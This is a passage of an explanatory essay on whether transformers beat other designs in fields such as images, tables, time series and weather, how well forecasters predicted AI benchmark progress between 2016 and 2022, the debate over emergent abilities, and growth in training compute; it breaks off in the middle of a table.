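By March 2021 transformers had set records in nine fields, from machine translation to object detection. A list of records leaves out the fields where transformers had set none, so it can't show how often they came late or did worse than other designs. A field also stays on the list if another design later catches up, as happened with images.

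### Image classification

Besides using attention, researchers trained vision transformers for longer than older convolutional networks, with more heavily distorted pictures, and arranged their layers differently. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested how much the differences other than attention mattered. They built ConvNeXt by changing ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, step by step towards the design of Swin, the transformer that had set the detection record, without adding attention.

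| Change | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1 |
| Newer training recipe | 78.8 |
| More layers in the third of four stages | 79.4 |
| Image cut into squares of 4 by 4 pixels at the start | 79.5 |
| A separate filter for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5 |
| Middle of each block four times as wide as its ends | 80.6 |
| Filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3, placed earlier in the block | 80.6 |
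| Fewer activation functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer and simpler normalisation layers | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0 |
| Swin-T, a transformer of similar cost | 81.3 |

The newer training recipe, which included 300 passes through the data instead of 90, added 2.7 points of accuracy, just over half of the 5.2-point gap between the original ResNet-50 and Swin-T. Most of the other changes copied features of transformers that don't depend on attention. For example, an ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and channels (the different numbers stored at each position) in one operation. ConvNeXt uses two operations, much as a transformer first mixes positions with attention and then processes each token separately. The larger filters did not improve accuracy overall, but they recovered the accuracy lost in an earlier change that reduced computation.

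The result held for bigger networks. After pretraining on 14 million images, the Large ConvNeXt scored 87.5% and the Large Swin 87.3%. In the same detection system, they scored 54.8 and 53.9 on COCO. But the Vision Transformer had shown its full advantage only with 303 million images, so these tests left open whether convolution would fall behind with more data.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind addressed that question in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared their performance with published results for transformers trained on a 3-billion-image version of the same collection.

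| Model | Design | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280,000 |

The comparison is best read as a tie, because the small differences in compute depend on the chip. The hours for the transformers are estimates, and NFNets were designed to run well on the TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, ViT-g needed 210,000 hours and SoViT 230,000, while Smith and colleagues estimate about 250,000 for the NFNet (they wrote "250", evidently meaning thousands).

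Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers needed less compute than ResNets. Smith and colleagues argue that many studies compared transformers with weak baselines such as ResNets. They allow that transformers may have a practical advantage, because developers can use similar components for images and other data. That would help explain why transformers displaced convolutional networks in so much vision research without a clear lead in accuracy.

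### Image generation

The best-known image generators of 2022 used diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and a network learns to predict the noise. *DeltaDeno* (2025), a paper on generating pictures of defects, gives the formula for the noisy picture as z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε, where z₀ is the original, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set the mixture at step t. If a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is −1, α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network correctly predicts −1, the program can recover the pixel as (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, with a caption guiding the predictions.

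The network that predicted the noise was usually a U-Net, a mostly convolutional design that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so the network can use both local and global information. *EMoE* (2025) gives this as the reason U-Nets became standard. Convolution also needed less computation than attention between individual pixels. For DALL-E 2's pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, attention with one token per pixel would need about 1.1 trillion query–key pairs in each layer. Researchers had also used U-Nets since the first influential diffusion models of 2020, and *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the model behind Stable Diffusion as examples of models that used them.

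Transformers still did part of the work in all three systems:

- In OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (April 2022), a transformer turned the caption into a CLIP image vector, and a diffusion network turned that vector into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion networks enlarged it, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning*.
- Google's Imagen (May 2022) used a T5 language model to process the caption. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the diffusion network.
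- Stable Diffusion ran diffusion on a compressed version of the picture. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how attention layers inside its U-Net took their queries from the picture and their keys and values from the caption.

Google's Parti (June 2022) did the whole task with transformers. Like the first DALL-E, it predicted a picture's tokens one after another from a caption, but it also used a transformer to convert between pictures and tokens. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports that the version with 20 billion parameters achieved an FID of 7.23 on COCO without training on it, compared with 7.27 for Imagen, a diffusion model. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The gap of 0.04 is too small to rank the two designs. Parti shows that transformers could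 match diffusion in 2022, though diffusion was more common.

Hardly anyone had tried a transformer as the core of a diffusion model before December 2022, so their absence there was not a sign that they had failed. That month, *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer that took squares of the compressed picture as tokens. A 256-by-256-pixel picture became only 256 tokens. The largest model beat all earlier U-Net diffusion models at generating ImageNet pictures by category, and quality improved with more computation.

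Text-to-image systems took longer to switch to transformers. *oboro* (2025) dates the use of U-Nets in mainstream models to about 2023, and names Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora among the systems built on diffusion transformers. By May 2025, *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) described the U-Net as replaced in advanced diffusion models. Transformers had taken over the U-Net's role, but the systems still used diffusion.

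### Tables of data

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each property. The usual tool for making predictions from these tables was a collection of decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, and ends with a prediction. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

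*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree-based methods with two transformers and two simpler neural networks on 45 datasets. Most tests used up to 10,000 training rows. The researchers tried about 400 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each method and dataset, because results depend on these choices. The tree-based methods performed better whether each method was allowed one combination or hundreds, and they were also faster to train.

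To find out why, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the data. When they smoothed out abrupt changes in the values to be predicted, the trees became much less accurate but the neural networks hardly changed. This suggests that the networks had already been missing abrupt changes, such as a risk that jumps at a certain age, in the original data. Tables also contain many useless columns. Removing up to half of them barely affected the trees, which can ignore them, but useless columns did more harm to some of the neural networks.

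TabPFN, first published in 2022, changed the result by using a transformer differently. It trains on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table's labelled rows and a row to predict, it then answers without changing its parameters, much as GPT-3 uses examples in a prompt. The first version could handle only 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues had excluded datasets with fewer than 3,000 rows, so their benchmark did not cover the small tables TabPFN was built for.

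By June 2025, neural networks and pretrained models for small tables matched or beat boosted trees in *TabArena* (2025), a comparison of 16 models on 51 datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method it tested, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose.

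Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, claims a wider lead in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Its best version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, and it can now handle tables of up to a million rows. On a harder benchmark in the same report, however, carefully tuned networks without attention still did best on large tables, on predictions for groups absent from the training data (such as a new hospital), and on predictions for later dates. These conditions are common in practice, so transformers have only partly overtaken other methods on tables.

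### Time series

Time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity use, seem ideal for transformers, and from 2019 researchers published several transformer designs for long forecasts. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared five of these designs with one of the simplest possible models.

The simple model computes each future value as a weighted sum of past values. In the formula X̂ = WX, X holds the last L values, X̂ holds the next T, and W is a T × L matrix of weights. Forecasting 96 values from 336 past ones takes 32,256 weights, far fewer than even a small transformer has. The table gives the average squared error over the next 96 steps for this model, three of the transformers, and a rule that repeats the last value.

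| Dataset | Linear model | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | Repeat last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.259 |

Across nine datasets, the linear model and two slight variants of it usually had errors 20% to 50% lower than the best transformer's, although the lead was under 1% on one dataset of electrical transformer temperatures. On exchange rates, repeating the last value beat every transformer, probably because the transformers had fitted random jumps in the training data.

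Zeng and colleagues attribute the transformers' weak results to attention, which does not itself account for the order of its inputs. Position vectors restore some of the order, but losing the rest matters more for temperature readings than for words, because a single reading means little outside its sequence while a word still has meaning. They also found that most of the transformers did not improve when given a longer history. Earlier papers had missed the problem because they compared transformers with older methods that forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in, so errors accumulated. The transformers predicted all steps at once, which may account for much of their apparent advantage.

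The explanation based on order now looks too strong. PatchTST, a transformer published as a preprint in November 2022, used runs of consecutive values as tokens and had lower errors than the linear model on most of the same datasets. Most later forecasting models used the same kind of token. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), a transformer with no special design for time series matched the leading models when trained with a good recipe. The failures of 2022 therefore came more from the choice of tokens and training than from attention itself.

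Developers now pretrain forecasting models on many series and apply them to new ones without further training. In October 2026, Mistral AI reported in *Timestral* that its transformer ranked first on three public benchmarks. On one of them, GIFT-Eval, its error was 0.658 times that of a forecast that repeats the previous season. TiRex-2, whose predecessor used a modern form of the LSTM, scored 0.678, so the transformer's lead over recurrent designs is narrow.

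Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that developers can tune their models to such benchmarks. They created new tests by altering the trends, seasonal patterns and other features of benchmark data, then ran seven pretrained models on them. Google's TimesFM 3.0, also a transformer, was the most accurate. This result is more believable because two of the researchers had helped create a rival model, Timer, and a later version of Timer was also tested.

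### Board games and weather

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, combined a convolutional network with a search through possible moves. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program in 2022, was also convolutional. Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the end of that year, used a small network without convolution or attention. A move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so Stockfish can update its previous calculation and examine millions of positions a second. A larger network might evaluate each position better, but Stockfish would have time to examine far fewer positions.

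Transformers have since improved at chess without taking the lead. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, switched to a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer that reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without using search. But it had learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and Stockfish was still the usual champion among chess programs in 2025.

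Weather services in 2022 relied on simulations that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, a transformer with Swin-style windows in three dimensions, appeared in November. DeepMind's GraphCast, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh around the globe, followed in December. Both teams reported that their learned models had smaller errors than the leading simulation, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on most of the quantities they tested. GraphCast's team also reported beating Pangu-Weather on almost every measure they could compare, so a transformer held the record for little more than seven weeks at most.

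Later models combined the two approaches. In February 2025 the European Centre put a learned model, AIFS, into regular service alongside its physical simulation. AIFS has a transformer in the middle and graph layers on either side. It starts from an estimate of the current weather, which the simulation helps to produce.

### Breadth with these fields included

| Field | Best design at the end of 2022 | Position in the latest results |
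|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Transformers and convolution about level | Still level in the 2023 comparison |
| Image generation | Diffusion with a convolutional core, about level with Parti | Transformers lead, mostly inside diffusion models |
| Tables | Trees, except perhaps on very small tables | Transformers lead on many tables, but not on the largest |
| Time series | Linear models, with PatchTST just ahead on some tests | Transformers lead narrowly |
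| Board games | Convolution in Go, a small simple network in chess | Transformers still behind in chess |
| Weather | Physical simulation in use, with learned models just overtaking it | Designs that mix transformers and graph networks |

Image classification and image generation are among the nine fields where transformers had set a record, so adding the other four fields in this section makes 13. If one record counts as success, transformers had succeeded in nine of the 13 by the end of 2022, or 11 if the November preprints on weather and time series are included. If success means a clear lead at that date, both image fields drop out and the total is at most seven, just over half. By 2026, image generation, tables and time series would raise that total to ten, assuming transformers kept their lead in the other seven.

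The median lag to a first record also grows, from 28 months among the original nine fields to 40 months among all 13. The median of 13 lags is the seventh shortest, so it stays at 40 months whether the four added fields had their first record in November 2022, later or never.

These fractions still depend on which fields are listed and how they are divided. The first nine were chosen because transformers did well in them, and the four added fields because they are well-known cases where transformers had trouble. Splitting "tables" into credit, medicine and retail would lower the share for 2022, and splitting "language" into its many tasks would raise it. A fairer count would start from the fields that had an established benchmark in June 2017, before anyone knew the results.

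## What forecasters expected between 2016 and 2022

Forecasts recorded before the results existed are free of the hindsight that affects a count of successful fields. One large set dates from 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 researchers (21%) replied. Among other questions, they asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so a few medians are based on as few as 24 answers.

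Levermore (2023) judged which of the tasks AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table shows six of the tasks. Each date is 2016 plus the median number of years in the survey.

| Task | Median forecast | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Beat the best human players at StarCraft II | 2022 | No |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | 2023 | Yes |
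| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | No |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | No |

Some of these verdicts could have gone the other way. In the Python task, the system gets only a definition of a sorted list and examples of a sorting method at work, but Codex's training data must have included many sorting programs, so "yes" is generous. The verdict on essays is strict, because Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, counted essay writing among the tasks that ChatGPT and GPT-4 achieved within months of mid-2022. On StarCraft, the researchers were slightly too optimistic, since AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players but did not beat the best.

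Levermore scored all 32 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. These figures are approximate, because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey.

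By Levermore's estimate, the researchers expected about nine of the tasks to be possible by then, and ten were. The total was close because two errors offset each other. AI achieved only four of the eight tasks the researchers had given at least an even chance, missing three computer-game tasks and folding laundry. But it also achieved six of the 24 tasks they thought less likely. Five of those six produce text or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of open question and explaining the moves in a game. The researchers underestimated progress in language, the field where transformers were strongest.

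### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. For each of four benchmarks, participants gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

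Forecasts closed at the end of September 2021. The table gives the central forecasts for the first date and the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Small photographs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
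| Something Something v2 | Naming hand actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |

Progress on MATH was "much faster than predicted", according to Steinhardt's talk summary *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). Forecasters overestimated progress on robustness to attack, however.

Forecasters normally miss their central estimate, so how much probability they gave to the actual result matters more. Suppose two people expect a score of 57% on MMLU, and the actual score is 68%. One has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a 14% chance of 68% or more. The other has a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives about 1 chance in 8,000. Both miss by 11 points, but only the second has reason to think that their whole picture of the field was wrong.

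The results on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, fell far into the upper tail of the Hypermind forecasters' distributions. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. On the other two benchmarks, the results were far from the centre of the forecasts but within the range the forecasters had considered plausible.

If a forecaster's 90% intervals are accurate and four questions are independent, two or more results will fall outside the intervals about 5% of the time. These questions were not independent, because better language models tend to raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The two misses are therefore weaker evidence that the intervals were inaccurate than two independent misses would be.

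The size of the MATH error also depended on the exact deadline. The best published score was 6.9% until 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due, when Google published Minerva's 50.3%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

The later forecasts are a better test for that reason. The contest's median forecasts for MATH were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023. It was 94.8% on 1 January 2025, according to the result recorded on the forecasting website Metaculus for the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021). Forecasters who expected slow progress on MATH were wrong whichever date is used for the comparison.

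Researchers would probably have done worse than the forecasters. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if that trend continued. Steinhardt, who thinks he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters predicted more than 50% accuracy by 2025. This is weak evidence about researchers in general, since hardly any had published a forecast.

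### Did the contest's design cause the errors?

Hypermind's web page limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, which could have made them look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, a participant, later estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he thought it very likely that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit may explain some of the error on MMLU, but very little of it on MATH.

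A separate forecast supports this. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given roughly a three-in-four chance that the record would still be lower in 2026. They were paid for the work and used software that allowed any distribution, so neither a lack of effort nor the web page can explain the low forecast.

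Forecasts improved after Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023. His review, *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result of 86.4%, from GPT-4, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus was about as good or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU, with a July 2022 median of 72.5%.

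Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so readers can check whether he was right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the improvements that later raised the MATH score, including larger models and better use of step-by-step solutions, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Two good forecasts are too few to show lasting skill, but they show that someone who knew about Minerva could make reasonable predictions a year ahead.

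### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict risks to humanity, including climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers.

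By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

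| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of the four results in the table less than an even chance, and all four showed faster progress than they expected. This pattern is stronger evidence of error than any single forecast, because an expert who gives 25% to an event that then happens has not made a clear mistake. The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four.

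These numbers look worse for the forecasters because Minerva's result came out in the tournament's first month, so participants had time to take it into account. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had reached around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts after learning of the result.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, which is evidence against the idea that careful forecasters generally expect too little change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01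 million.

Despite their errors on AI, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but still did not beat the rule that extends the current trend.

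### Dates for general AI

Metaculus combines the predictions of its volunteer forecasters into a single distribution for each question. One of its best-known questions asks when a developer will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must hold a long conversation without judges recognising it as a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, do well on exam questions like those in MMLU, and write working programs.

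In the spring of 2022, the median date moved about a decade earlier. Google announced PaLM, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and DeepMind announced Gato within six weeks that April and May, and forecasters cited these systems when discussing the change. Minerva came out at the end of June, too late to have contributed.

The three systems differ in how strongly they support an earlier date. PaLM's results on reasoning problems are directly relevant to the exam and programming requirements. Gato was a single system, as the question requires, but it seems mostly to have stored separate skills, which makes it less relevant than it looks. DALL-E 2 generated images, which the question does not require.

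AI researchers' forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022. A 2016 survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the survey was repeated in 2022, the date was 2060. GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and Codex had all appeared between the two surveys. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

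Neither set of dates should carry much weight. In 2016, the survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet respondents put a 50% chance on this happening within 122 years for occupations and within 45 years for tasks. The change of wording shifted the forecast more than six years of progress or any of the announcements of spring 2022 did.

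Metaculus's record on narrower AI questions is mixed. A 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis of 69 resolved questions cites two earlier studies. One, from July 2021, found weak, inconclusive evidence across 64 questions that the site's forecasts tended to predict faster progress than occurred. The other, from March 2023, found that Metaculus's Brier score was worse on a set of AI questions than on all its questions. So before 2022 there was no clear sign that forecasters as a group underestimated AI.

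### Too little data, new methods or slow growth in spending

The Hypermind forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from on MATH. By mid-2021 there were results for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, both below 10%. The forecasters could infer little about how fast scores would rise from two low scores obtained by different methods.

That could explain why the central forecast was too low, but it doesn't justify confidence in that forecast. Forecasters could have looked at how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen after their release. The best score on the word-prediction test LAMBADA rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, and the best score on SuperGLUE nearly reached the human level in under ten months. A forecaster who considered these cases might still have expected a score of about 13% on MATH in June 2022, but would have treated a score of 50% as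 a realistic possibility.

New methods explain much more of the MATH result. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting both became known in early 2022, after the contest had closed. PaLM by itself scored below the forecast on MATH, and the rest of Minerva's score came from further training on mathematical text and from voting. The forecasters were therefore fairly close about how a larger general model would perform without these additions, although OpenAI's davinci-002 did somewhat better than they expected. They underestimated how much developers would improve such a model's results. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* had correctly said that better methods would be needed, and those methods arrived within 18 months.

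The gain on MMLU came largely from a better balance between model size and training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the record with a few solved examples in the prompt, the same way GPT-3 had been tested in 2020. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but it trained on more than four times as much text, using less than twice as much compute. A forecaster who extrapolated model size would have missed this gain.

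Participants in the 2022 tournament also expected inputs to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch put annual growth in spending on the largest training runs at 34% to 91%, while superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and experts 6% to 20%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, and growth of 34% multiplies it by more than 10. Superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch estimated 1.6 to 4.5. Such errors build up over time, so they could account for part of the tournament's underestimates for 2024 and 2025, but hardly for an error on MATH less than a year after the forecast.

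### Whether abilities appear abruptly

Some researchers offered a more basic reason for the misses: certain abilities can't be predicted from smaller models at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on such a task stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored almost zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, at 13 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting began to help one family of Google models only at about 10²³ FLOP.

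GPT-3 did no better than chance on the SuperGLUE task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause and proposed a model that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design and did much better than chance at 540 billion parameters, though not at 62 billion, so the change these experts proposed turned out not to be necessary.

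In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score the answers creates the jump. They start from a scaling law in which a model's error on each token falls smoothly with its number of parameters, N. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is a negative number. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, the probability of a correct answer is about p^L. This treats the tokens as independent, which is not strictly true.

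The next table applies the formula to five-token answers, using invented numbers. With α = −0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the exponent.

| Parameters | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
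| 1 trillion | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The models improve steadily with size when measured by the number of wrong tokens, but if only fully correct answers count, the two smallest show almost no ability and the two largest show a good deal. On a test of only 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly get none right, which would look like a complete lack of the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump with size, but when they measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models were more accurate than chance. The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of those abilities had appeared under one of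 two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

The argument is convincing for arithmetic, but less so for multiple-choice tests, where a model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. This explains a jump on one question. But the average over hundreds of questions jumps only if models switch to the correct answer on many of them at about the same size, and the scoring method does not explain why they would. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the error on each token fell smoothly even where accuracy was flat, but that this did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would rise.

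The dispute has continued. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and a survey of the research, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes such abilities as inherently unpredictable. The two sides disagree less about forecasting than they seem to. Forecasters in the Hypermind contest had to predict accuracy, regardless of how the error on each token changed. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, this was possible in principle for someone with token-level results from a series of models, but the forecasters had no such results for MATH.

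Abrupt abilities explain little of the forecasters' errors in the contest. GPT-3 had already scored 44% on MMLU in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing, so any jump on that benchmark happened before the forecasts began. On MATH, accuracy rose only moderately from the smallest Minerva model to the largest. The record jumped mainly because of the new training data and the voting, and a chart of accuracy against model size would not have included either.

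## How much of the pace came from compute and how much from the architecture

Between 2017 and 2022, developers greatly increased training compute and, for language tasks, replaced recurrent networks with transformers. Because these changes overlapped, benchmark scores alone can't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers measured how fast compute grew, how quickly a model's error falls as compute increases, and how much compute a better design saves.

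### Training compute from 2012 to 2022

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a convolutional network that won an ImageNet competition in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have multiplied it by seven.

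OpenAI's detailed write-up, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, describes two ways of estimating compute. Where a paper gave enough information, the team counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five or six days, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The team aimed to be within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold increase in compute they were measuring.

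OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and less to faster chips. It lists the original transformer separately from this trend, among important results that needed only modest compute. Its figure for the transformer is 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. That figure is also a third of the estimate for the big model in "Attention Is All You Need", which is the gap that an assumed utilisation of 33% would produce.

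OpenAI cautioned against being confident that the compute used in the largest training runs would soon stop doubling every 3.4 months. Carey (2018) replied two months later that training runs growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. Carey's forecast was closer to what happened. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the doubling had continued at the same rate, it would have been about 550 times as much.

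Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated OpenAI's analysis with 123 systems instead of 15 and divided the history into three eras. The table's last column applies each doubling time to the 66 months from June 2017 to the end of 2022.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth over 66 months |
|---|---|---|---|
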